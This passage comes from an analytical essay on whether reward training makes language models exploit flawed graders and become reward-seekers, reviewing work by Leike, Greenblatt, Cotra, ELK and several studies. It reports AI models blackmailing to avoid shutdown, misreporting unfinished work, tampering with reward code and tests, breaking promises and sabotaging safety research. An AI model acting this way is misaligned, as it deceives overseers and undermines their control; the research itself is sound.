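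The formula for the optimal policy shows why task difficulty matters so much. If an automatic grader gives the same reward to any attempt that passes, honest or not, optimization multiplies the probabilities of honest successes and successful cheats by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the base policy. Suppose that on an easy task, the base policy succeeds honestly in 60% of attempts and by cheating in 0.5%. Under strong optimization, nearly every attempt passes, and fewer than 1% of the passes are cheats. On a hard task with the same rate of cheating but only 0.1% honest successes, 83% of the passes are cheats.

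Real training is messier, since a model can carry over either honest skills or cheating from one task to another. But the calculation shows a problem with premise 2, because training can find a complex exploit if it is easier to reach than the honest solution. As developers set harder tasks for more capable models, sophisticated exploits can meet that condition.

These cases are weaker evidence about human raters, because a person reading the code would become suspicious and reject some solutions that a test program gives full marks. Only the OpenAI case in the table comes from a training run. The others show how finished models behave, which is only indirect evidence of what their training rewarded. None of the cases shows that training on human preferences leads a model to manipulate people.

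### Leike's optimism and Greenblatt's complaints

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He had become nervous in early 2025 because Claude Sonnet 3.7 frequently hacked test cases, o1 and o3 were often deceptive, and most of the heavily trained models of that period would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down.

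The blackmail matters for premise 2 because Simplicia thought threats of this kind were unlikely. The models made the threats in invented scenarios where they had something to gain, not as a way to win over raters. So these models could threaten people when a threat looked useful, which again suggests that complexity wasn't what had held them back.

Leike found it reassuring that the behaviour was easy to change. Anthropic added example answers, new prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for its reward models. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of this kind of misbehaviour was close to zero. He also reports large improvements between May and November 2025 on automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too.

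A model might behave well in an audit because it recognizes the test. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that was causing much of this awareness in Opus 4.5. The model then became both less aware of tests and less misaligned, so Leike thinks test awareness had little effect on the audit results. His evidence supports optimism, but for a different reason than the simplicity argument gives. Training did find serious misbehaviour, and developers then removed what they could see.

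He doesn't claim that this will always work. People can still read and understand what models produce, and he calls this alignment "on easy mode". Anthropic worked for much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear success criteria, but had made little progress.

Ryan Greenblatt worries about those tasks in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). In his experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. When he asks a model whether it followed all the instructions, it typically answers right away that it didn't.

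Greenblatt also had models review each other's work. Some write-ups convinced the reviewer that a model had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. The reviewers' scores sometimes correlated surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. A commenter on Leike's post similarly worries that if alignment research is left to AI, with closely related models doing the work and checking it, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

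This is one researcher's experience, and he uses the models in an unusual way, running them for long periods on very difficult tasks. He hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell clear, deliberate lies. Leike and Greenblatt may also both be right, because the audits look for dramatic misbehaviour such as blackmail, while Greenblatt describes everyday sloppiness on work that is hard to check.

Of all these cases, the misleading write-ups come closest to the manipulation of raters that premise 2 says is too complex, although the reviewers they fooled were AI models. Greenblatt suspects that they come from a jumble of habits rather than a single plan, and that these habits scored well in training because graders of hard-to-check tasks missed the problems. Leaving out a failed step, listing everything that went well, and adding a row of check marks are all simple. Training could have found each of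 them separately, and together they can mislead a reviewer quite effectively.

The models that Leike and Greenblatt discuss now have successors. Greenblatt expected improvement. He gave a 70% chance that the problems would shrink greatly within a year on work like his, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about whether an answer is good.

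## Is the intended behaviour simpler than the exploit?

Premise 3 of the optimists' argument is that the behaviour developers want is simple. If it is, a training process biased towards simple solutions should tend to produce that behaviour, even when other behaviours would earn the same reward.

### The case that values are simple

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose defend a version of this premise in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They argue that a society's basic values can't be very complex, because almost everyone understands and shares them, and children learn them within a few years. Science can become extremely complicated because specialists each learn a small part of it, but everybody has to learn the basic values.

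Belrose and Pope also think that models learn values early. Language models can already judge complicated moral questions, and they argue that a model that learns morality first will want to stay moral as it becomes more powerful. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* supports part of this argument. Developers first train models on a vast amount of human writing, so the models have to grasp concepts like honesty and helpfulness very early.

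How quickly children learn something is an imperfect measure of its complexity, though. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Steven Byrnes attributes human kindness mostly to innate drives that evolved, and much less to parents' rewards and punishments. If so, children learn values quickly partly because they are born with much of what they need. A network without those drives might need a longer description of the same values, although pretraining on human text could make up some of the difference.

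Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, guesses that human values could be described in less than a gigabyte, or eight billion bits. That is a rough upper limit, but a rule that rewards longer answers might need just a few dozen bits. Human values could therefore be simple compared with science and still be much more complex than the exploits.

Besides values, the intended behaviour requires knowledge. "Tell the truth" is a short rule, but an assistant has to know tax law to follow it on a tax question, whereas it can agree with the user without that knowledge.

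### Knowing what people want

Samin's main objection is that understanding values isn't the same as acting on them. He expects that any smart AI would easily understand human values, and that this would also make it easier for the AI to play along during training. Another reply, *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, compares this to birth control. People invented it because they wanted things that used to lead to children, not because they misunderstood how reproduction works. Contraception let them have those things without having children.

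Chat assistants already show a mild form of this gap. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, even though they could identify the correct poet.

Belrose and Pope place more emphasis on developers' control over training. Parents can only influence a child's brain from outside, whereas developers adjust a network's weights directly. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose says this advantage applies to many kinds of AI, not just language models. But direct access to the weights only lets developers push a network towards whatever their reward favours. If the reward model scores agreeing with users above correcting them, gradient descent will strengthen agreement as directly as it would have strengthened honesty.

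Byrnes objects to another part of the essay, which stresses that innate human drives are simple. He agrees they are simple, and estimates that those related to compassion would fit in a few hundred lines of pseudocode. But nobody knows what those lines are, so he doesn't see how their simplicity helps. A commenter suggests that simple drives should at least be easier to discover by experiment. That seems right, but developers can't use them as a reward until somebody finds them.

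The reward in RLHF approximates what adults prefer, rather than an innate drive. Byrnes illustrates the difference with humour. The innate drive behind laughter might depend on certain hormone levels and brain signals, and an adult's sense of humour is very different. A reward model learns something like the adult's sense of humour. Premise 3 therefore has to be tested against the choices adult raters make, including their mistakes.

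### Reporting the truth or predicting the rater

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes two solutions that fit the same human labels, only one of which is honest. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after the machinery takes a given action. To forecast well, it has to model what is really happening in the room, even when a thief has tampered with a camera. The developers want to ask whether the diamond is still there, so they train a second part, the reporter, to answer, using scenes simple enough for people to label.

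The reporter could learn to be a *direct translator*, which puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both give the same answer on every scene that people labelled correctly. But if a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that the reporter may become a human simulator just because that is a simpler way to produce answers, even if it has no goal of looking good.

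The direct translator seems simpler at first. It needs a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones, whereas the human simulator needs a model of how people reason. A complexity penalty would then favour honesty, as premise 3 implies.

However, the length of the dictionary depends on the predictor. Suppose the predictor represents the world as atoms. To report how many people are in the room, the direct translator needs a definition of a person in terms of atoms. If the predictor used a lower level of physics, the definition would probably be longer. The human simulator would stay the same size, because people reason the same way whatever the predictor does. With a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be simpler than the direct translator.

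A penalty on computing time looks more promising, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But this penalty could also favour a bad shortcut. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. A reporter could save time by answering "safe" once it has computed that either the diamond will stay or people will believe it stayed, without working out whether the theft happens.

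*ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. This fails too, because a human simulator can choose its answers at random from the possibilities that fit the video. If the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, so is this randomized version.

These counterexamples don't show that real networks learn human simulators. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works whatever computation the predictor uses, so they reject a method if it has one plausible failure. The direct translator may be easier to learn in language models, because they are trained on human text and probably share many human concepts. But pretraining also teaches them to predict what people will write, which is most of what a human simulator needs. If the two are about equally complex, a small amount of evidence in the training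 data could determine which one the model learns.

Rater mistakes are evidence of this kind, and they always favour the human simulator. When people mislabel a scene in a predictable way, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets a lower loss than the direct translator, which gives the correct answer.

### When honesty earns less

Ajeya Cotra applies the same reasoning to rewards in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes. She imagines a company that trains a very capable AI called Alex on many kinds of tasks, using human feedback and automatic rewards. When the evaluators are wrong about something and Alex knows better, Alex gets more reward by saying what they believe. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, for example, saying that the Earth orbits the Sun would probably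 have lowered its reward. Today's evaluators presumably have mistaken beliefs too.

Cotra compares plain honesty with "playing the training game", her term for making one's behaviour look as good as possible to the evaluators, whatever they intended. Both strategies earn the same reward when the evaluators judge correctly, but honesty earns less when they can be fooled. The developers could at best make the rewards equal, and only by removing every case in which Alex, the model in her scenario, could see that dishonesty would earn more.

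In the *Appendices* to the post, Cotra considers whether training could favour honesty because it is simpler. She accepts that this is possible if honesty earns almost as much reward as dishonesty, but expects the difference to be too large. A model might learn to dislike tricks while it is still bad at them, but she thinks consistent rewards for deception would overcome that dislike. Optimists sometimes add that gradient descent generalizes surprisingly well, but Cotra thinks it is surprisingly good at finding models that earn a high reward, which is not reassuring if the reward favours dishonesty.

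Her argument is a thought experiment about an AI far more capable than any that existed in 2022. How strongly it applies to ordinary RLHF depends on how often raters score honest answers lower, and by how much. In most of the preference data analysed so far, raters favoured agreement only slightly, so it matters whether a slight bias can outweigh a preference for simplicity.

### What a predictable error is worth

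Compression offers a way to compare the two. Suppose somebody wants to send a list of the raters' choices in as few bits as possible. They first send a model of the raters, then the choices themselves, using short codes for the choices the model expects. The best model minimizes the sum:

total length = bits for the model + bits for the choices, given the model

A rule is worth adding only if it saves more bits than are needed to describe it, as in Marty and colleagues' compression theory.

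Consider pairs of equally good answers. A model that knows only about quality gives each answer a 50% chance, so it needs 1 bit per choice. If raters choose the longer answer 55% of the time, a model that includes length needs, on average:

−0.55 · log₂(0.55) − 0.45 · log₂(0.45) ≈ 0.9928 bits

This saves about 0.0072 bits per comparison. The rule could take only 30 bits, 20 to pick out one of a million features that a network already represents and 10 to set its weight. The total saving would match the rule's length after about 4,150 comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons, the saving would be about 720 bits, enough to justify a rule 24 times as long.

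| Raters choose the longer answer | Saving per comparison | Comparisons that pay for a 30-bit rule | Longest rule worth adding for 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0003 bits | 104,000 | 29 bits |
| 55% | 0.0072 bits | 4,150 | 720 bits |
| 60% | 0.029 bits | 1,030 | 2,900 bits |
| 70% | 0.119 bits | 250 | 11,900 bits |

The saving grows roughly with the square of the bias, measured as distance from 50%, so a 60% preference saves about four times as much as a 55% one. The 55% figure is only an illustration. Raters in the WebGPT data chose the longer answer about that often, but some of those answers were presumably better.

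In this example, the intended rule, "reward quality", is 30 bits shorter than the exploit, "reward quality and length", but the exploit gives the shorter total description after 4,150 comparisons. Premise 3 could therefore be true and still not prevent an exploit that raters reward. When raters make a predictable mistake and there is enough data, simplicity keeps the mistake out of the model only if the mistake takes many bits to describe. With a 55% preference, including a mistake that takes 10,000 bits to describe would shorten the total only after about 1.4 million comparisons. A preference for length takes far fewer bits than that, and so does a preference for agreement if the network already represents what the user believes.

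A rule saves bits only on the comparisons it helps to predict. Suppose one prompt in a hundred contains a false belief, and raters choose the answer that endorses it 60% of the time. A 30-bit rule about false beliefs would then need around 103,000 comparisons in total to save the 30 bits it takes to state. A broader rule that favours all agreement could offset its own length much sooner, because raters also like agreement with true claims.

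By the same arithmetic, if the direct translator is 1,000 bits shorter than the human simulator, and the simulator saves 0.0072 bits per comparison by predicting human mistakes, the direct translator loses its advantage after about 140,000 comparisons. If the mistakes are as weak as a 51% preference, this takes about 3.5 million comparisons.

### Why real training might do better

Optimists can fairly reply that training isn't ideal compression. Training doesn't impose a 30-bit penalty on a network for adding a rule, and developers usually stop long before the network has learned everything that would help it predict the raters' choices.

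Stopping training early helps against mistakes that take a long time to learn. It helps much less against length, because answers can grow longer very early in training, as they did in the dialogue experiment by Park and colleagues. If developers stopped soon enough to prevent that, the model would probably have learned little about quality.

Better data would reduce the saving. Lowering the raters' preference for longer answers from 55% to 51% cuts the saving by a factor of 25. Christiano and colleagues propose penalizing an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative. A rater who saw two equally good answers would then express no preference, so there would be nothing for a length rule to predict.

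Christiano and colleagues also suggest training an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong, so that fewer confident mistakes enter the data. Developers could look for the few examples that most push the reporter towards simulating people, then carefully relabel or discard them. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. They consider imperfect data a more manageable problem than a training process that favours the human simulator even when the data are perfect.

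Cotra is less hopeful about better feedback. She discusses a scheme in which Alex answers questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, while people who know it's round grade its honesty. Developers could repeat this with increasingly well-informed graders, hoping that Alex learns to be honest with everybody. But the series must end with the best graders they can find. Alex could always answer as if those graders were judging, and it would still gain by repeating the mistakes they share.

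More varied feedback can also help. Cotra describes an experiment in which an agent was trained to collect gems in a maze. Every gem in training was yellow, and the agent later went for yellow objects instead of gems. Training with gems of many colours would probably have prevented this. Varied raters might similarly prevent a reward model from learning human biases, if their mistakes cancel out.

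Suppose half the raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the other half choose the shorter one 60% of the time. Across all raters, length doesn't predict the choice, so a length rule saves no bits. But if something in the prompt reveals which kind of rater will judge, a model that uses the clue saves 0.029 bits per comparison, though its rule is slightly longer. Cotra expects a capable AI to pick up such clues, for instance about an evaluator's politics. She also thinks some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone, and mixing raters can't cancel a bias they all share.

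### Strong models with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a capable model trained on flawed labels learns the task or the flaws. They had small models label the training data for much larger ones. They then compared each large model, the student, with its small teacher and with the same large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the model trained on correct labels gets 90%, a student that gets 75% has recovered half the gap.

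The students consistently did better than their teachers. In one experiment, GPT-4 learned language tasks from a teacher about as capable as GPT-2 and performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. This experiment used a modified loss that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its confident answers when they differed from the teacher's. Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. This is good evidence for a form of premise 3. Pretraining had apparently given the students some representation of the intended task, which made the task easier to learn than the teacher's errors.

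Other results from the same work are less encouraging. When the task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, which is a reward model's job, students typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap. In another test, the researchers added the teacher's label to the text of each question, making it trivial to copy, and the students hardly improved on their teachers. As in the compression example, students learn errors that are easy to predict, even when they could have done better without them.

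Later theoretical work describes when a student can beat its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for one class of prediction problems and under certain assumptions:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. A student that copies its teacher exactly has no disagreement with it, so improvement is not guaranteed. For classification, the paper finds that the main limits are the quality of the teacher and the training objective, and it recommends stopping training before the student starts to fit the teacher's mistakes.

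*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) attributes the improvement to the student correcting some of the wrong labels and extending what it has learned to cases that the labels didn't cover. Correction should be easiest for isolated mistakes that conflict with the other labels. A slight preference for longer answers runs through the whole dataset, so the other labels don't contradict it, and extending it to new cases would spread the bias.

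The models in the 2023 experiments are now obsolete, and Burns and colleagues warned that the results might be too optimistic because a small network's mistakes differ from a person's. Pretraining gives every language model a lot of practice at predicting people, but it had given GPT-4 little practice at predicting a much smaller network's mistakes.

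## Do many small exploits become a general pursuit of reward?

A policy can learn to pad its answers without having any concept of a reward model. But if training rewards dozens of such habits, the policy might replace them all with a single strategy of working out what the grader scores highly and doing that. (A grader is anything that scores a model's output, such as a reward model or a test program.) Researchers call this disposition *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model could exploit flaws that never came up in its training, so fixing the exploits developers had already seen would not be enough.

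Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from *reward hacking*, another name for using exploits. In a famous early case of reward hacking, a boat in a racing game learned to spin in circles because that scored points, but the program controlling the boat had no concept of reward. Reward-seeking can also occur without hacking. A model might notice that it could cheat on a programming test but solve the problem honestly because it expects a grader to catch it. Its output would look the same as that of a model that never thought of cheating.

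### When one rule is cheaper than many

The argument that many small exploits become a general pursuit of reward is partly about simplicity. Suppose each exploit takes 30 bits to describe, as in the earlier compression example, and "do what the grader likes" takes 200. Seven separate exploits would take 210 bits, which is more than the general rule, and fifty would take 1,500.

However, the general rule doesn't help a model that has no information about what the grader rewards. If the model has to learn each of the grader's preferences during training, it still needs about 30 bits for each, plus 200 bits for the general rule. The rule saves bits only if the model has already learned about graders in pretraining, or if the prompt contains clues about what a particular grader rewards.

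Alex Turner argues for the opposing view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Like Simplicia in Davis's dialogue, he stresses that reinforcement strengthens whatever earned reward before. A model that earned reward by padding an answer doesn't become more inclined to think about reward unless it was already thinking about reward when it acted. On this view, training on many small exploits leaves the model with separate habits.

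Turner's argument doesn't rule out reward-seeking, though. If a model sometimes reasons about its grader during training, and this helps it score well, reinforcement will strengthen that reasoning too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) collect signs that both conditions now hold. Anthropic monitored the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. With Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the training reward. This suggests the representation was helping, although interfering with a model's activations can also harm its performance in other ways.

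### A model taught what reward models like

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately constructed the clearest case of small exploits turning into a general pursuit of reward. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they invented 52 errors that reward models might make. For example, the fictional reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it ruins the dish, and lower scores to answers that tell someone to see a doctor.

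The researchers wrote no rule telling the model to exploit these errors. They first continued the pretraining of Claude 3.5 Haiku on machine-written news articles, company memos and paper abstracts that described the errors as real findings. After this stage, the model had learned about the errors but exploited them about as often as before. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 errors, using supervised examples followed by reinforcement learning. The simulated reward left out the other five, and the researchers removed any supervised example where one of those five could have come up.

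The model began to exploit the five held-out errors much more often anyway. Two other ways of choosing the five gave similar results.

In a second test, the researchers put several news articles in the prompt, one of which reported a newly discovered error, such as a preference for needless code blocks. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer contained a needless code block. To check that the model hadn't just become suggestible, they repeated the test with articles that attributed similar preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians. The difference between the two cases was close to zero before the model learned to exploit the 47 errors and rose during that training, which would be hard to explain if the model had learned only 47 separate habits.

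But the researchers had made this possible by planting knowledge of the errors in training documents. When they repeated the training without the documents, the model exploited the held-out errors and the new ones much less. Rewarding 47 exploits was not enough by itself, which fits the calculation in bits. The planted knowledge was also unusually well organized, because the documents presented every error as a bias of reward models and so gave the model a ready-made category to generalize over.

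The supervised examples are another reason for caution, because Marks and colleagues produced them by prompting the same model, and training may have copied a disposition that the prompts created. This can't be the whole explanation, because a version trained by reinforcement learning alone also generalized. The supervised examples mainly ensured that the model tried the exploits often enough for the reward to strengthen them.

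The experiment also tested how easily outsiders could discover the general disposition. Four teams of researchers who knew nothing about the training investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data all succeeded, one of them after a single researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The fourth, which could only chat with the model, found less than 15% of the odd behaviours in more than 70 hours of combined work and didn't identify their common cause. One difficulty was that somebody might have trained the model to show each oddity separately. The model had also been trained to hide its objective, so the task may have been harder than it would be with a model that picked up reward-seeking by accident.

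In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO on pairs of answers, one exploiting many of the errors and the other few. The model again generalized to five held-out errors. Supervised training on only the high-scoring answers generalized less well, perhaps because it included no low-scoring answers for contrast.

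They also found a single internal feature that was active when the model cited a country's population for no reason, wrote numbers with needless decimal places, or recommended a film nobody had asked about. The same feature was active on the documents describing the errors. The model may therefore have learned one mechanism for many exploits. However, in the original Llama the feature responded to chemistry and other technical text, and its activity alone doesn't show that it causes the exploits. A better test would be to switch the feature off and check whether all the exploits stop.

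### From flattery to tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model at Anthropic on a series of tasks with flawed rewards, each allowing a more serious kind of cheating than the last. The model earned reward in an early task by agreeing with the user's politics, and in another by overrating the user's work. Later, it could earn reward by editing a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished.

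They then gave the model a task it hadn't been trained on, in which it could see and edit a copy of the code that calculated its reward. In 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730, the model changed the code to give itself a higher reward. In seven of those 45, it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference.

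Next, the researchers retrained the model to stop gaming the early tasks, including the ones involving sycophancy. Tampering became much rarer but didn't disappear. The drop suggests that flattery and tampering weren't completely separate habits. In another version, the researchers mixed ordinary harmlessness training into the series, but it didn't prevent tampering.

The link between small exploits and reward tampering looks weak, though. A model that had learned to do whatever earns reward would presumably have tampered in far more than one attempt in 730, unless it expected someone to notice. Editing a checklist to look good is also similar to editing a reward function, so the model may have extended a habit slightly instead of learning a general rule. The researchers had designed the tasks so that cheating was easy to discover and earned high reward, and ordinary training wouldn't usually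 take a model through a series of steps like this.

### Whose preferences a model follows

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for reward-seeking in a model that nobody had trained to seek reward. They couldn't just check whether the model did what its grader rewarded, because a model whose goal is to be useful also does that whenever the grader is right. So they used cases where the grader rewarded something different from what everyone else wanted.

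They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers one way of building a list in Python, and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The documents don't describe how any AI model behaves, so the copies can't simply imitate an example. Both copies then write code, and the researchers count how often each uses the first style. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates for the two copies, the measure is:

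gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

A positive gap means the model's output favors the grader's preference. Using log-odds instead of a simple difference makes features that start out very common comparable with ones that start out rare.

The documents have to describe the preferences of both the grader and users. When the researchers tried documents about only one, the models tended to assume that the other agreed, so a model might have adopted the grader's style because it expected users to like it too.

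To check the measure, researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. However, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, so the training may not have fully shifted this version towards users.

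The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint to cover three features of coding style, every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, and both directions of each disagreement. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. When the grader wasn't one of the two parties, the gap between them changed little. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests, but results on the other two were mixed.

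They also tested something more important than coding style, using a scenario in which a model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The last row converts the rates into the measure above.

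| How often the model broke its promise | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Documents: the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents: the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one, so it wasn't simply less honest. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model's honesty depend more on what the grader rewards. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

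The late checkpoint might also just be better at absorbing documents, or it might reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and concluded that none was sufficient. Better absorption would probably have widened the gaps between users and leadership too, but those gaps hardly changed.

They also ran a more direct test of whether small exploits become general, using two open models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. For one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The style concerns how a program builds a list, which has nothing to do with cheating on tests, so the training had apparently taught the models something broader. But the effect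 was much smaller in Kimi, and nobody has explained why.

The o3 result has also failed to replicate in one other model so far. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji used the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks. This was a course project on a less capable model, presumably with much less reinforcement learning than o3 had, so both results could be right. The Olmo result still counts against the idea that any such training produces reward-seeking.

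### Why varied training might favour the general strategy

If reward-seeking does grow during training, the next step is to explain which kinds of training make it grow. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

The basic idea is the same as in the study of inherited traits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a separate work, applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology to a small simulated policy:

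change in the trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which one step of training changes that answer's probability. Shapira and colleagues' formula for agreement with false beliefs is a special case in which ω = e^(r/β)/Z.

A trait can spread without earning reward itself, as in the earlier model of length and confidence. In the simulation, the researchers kept the rewards fixed and changed only which answers carried the trait. The policy's reward rose identically each time, but the trait's frequency followed a different course. Reasoning about the grader could spread in this way if it happened to accompany good answers.

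According to van der Weij and colleagues, more varied training with the same total compute favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gets 24 rounds of training, divided equally among some number of tasks. Each task has a habit that works only on that task, and the model starts out using it in 1% of attempts. The model can also work out what the grader rewards, which succeeds on every task, but it starts out doing this only once in a million attempts. Each round doubles the odds of any strategy that earns reward, compared with behaviour that earns nothing. All 24 rounds therefore strengthen the general strategy, while each habit is strengthened only by the rounds on its own task.

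| Number of tasks | Rounds per task | Attempts using the habit | Attempts using the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | over 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 12 | 70% | 29% |
| 4 | 6 | 3% | 91% |
| 8 | 3 | under 1% | 94% |

When the model trains on only one task, the habit keeps its large head start over the general strategy. Training on four tasks gives the model too little practice on each to develop the separate habits, so it comes to rely on the general strategy instead.

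The starting rate also matters. If the model began by thinking about the grader once in a billion attempts, the general strategy would still account for less than 2% of attempts after 24 rounds on eight tasks. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, greater variety can make up for a lower starting rate, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. In the invented example, greater variety wouldn't be enough without more rounds of training.

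The example assumes that what a model learns about graders carries over perfectly between tasks and that habits don't carry over at all. Real training is somewhere in between. A habit like "edit the tests" works on many programming tasks, and knowing what one grader rewards may be useless for predicting what another rewards. The prediction is therefore strongest when the training tasks differ a lot but their graders have something in common.

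### How far learned cheating spreads

Training a model to cheat can also have effects that don't look like reward-seeking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic coding environments where the cheats worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it behaved worse in unrelated situations. It was willing to cooperate with malicious users, and when asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

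Sabotaging safety research wouldn't have earned the model any reward in training, so a model that only pursued reward would have no obvious reason to do it. The model seems to have learned to act like the sort of character that cheats. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, which supports this explanation.

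Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a similar effect in 2025 work by Owain Evans and colleagues. They trained a model to write insecure code, and it then suggested theft as a way to make money. The post contrasts this with a narrower result from August 2026. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of them broken or impossible to complete honestly. This model, called Hacker Opus, cheated often and inventively on graded tasks. On alignment tests that didn't involve grading, it was no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot and wouldn't try to escape onto the internet.

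Hacker Opus behaved badly when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. Unlike the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained, it seems to have behaved badly only in situations that resembled its training.

This could be reward-seeking, or it could be a broad habit of misbehaving whenever a grader is present. Changing what the grader rewards would show which. A reward-seeking model should refuse to help with the plot if it learns that the grader rewards refusals, just as the late o3 checkpoint kept its promises when its documents described a grader that rewards honesty. A model with the habit would help anyway.

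Nobody has established why the two Anthropic experiments had such different results. Qi and colleagues used a newer model and didn't set out to repeat the earlier experiment exactly, so either the starting model or the training environments could explain the difference. For small exploits, the narrower result suggests that learning to cheat doesn't necessarily make a model misbehave everywhere, but a model that behaves well in ordinary conversation may still behave badly when it expects a score.

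Meinke, who worked on both the o3 study and trait selection decomposition, thinks that current models are fairly consistently reward-seeking. He points to an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training surely hadn't rewarded them for attacking that company, so he concludes that they did it in pursuit of a high score. This is plausible, but a model that had learned to get around every obstacle might have done the same without pursuing a high score. The Olmo result and the large difference between gpt-oss-120b and Kimi also suggest that models vary more than he implies.

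### Chat assistants and human raters

Most of the evidence for reward-seeking in real training runs comes from programming and other tasks that a computer grades. Training a chat assistant on human preferences differs in ways that should make reward-seeking less useful.

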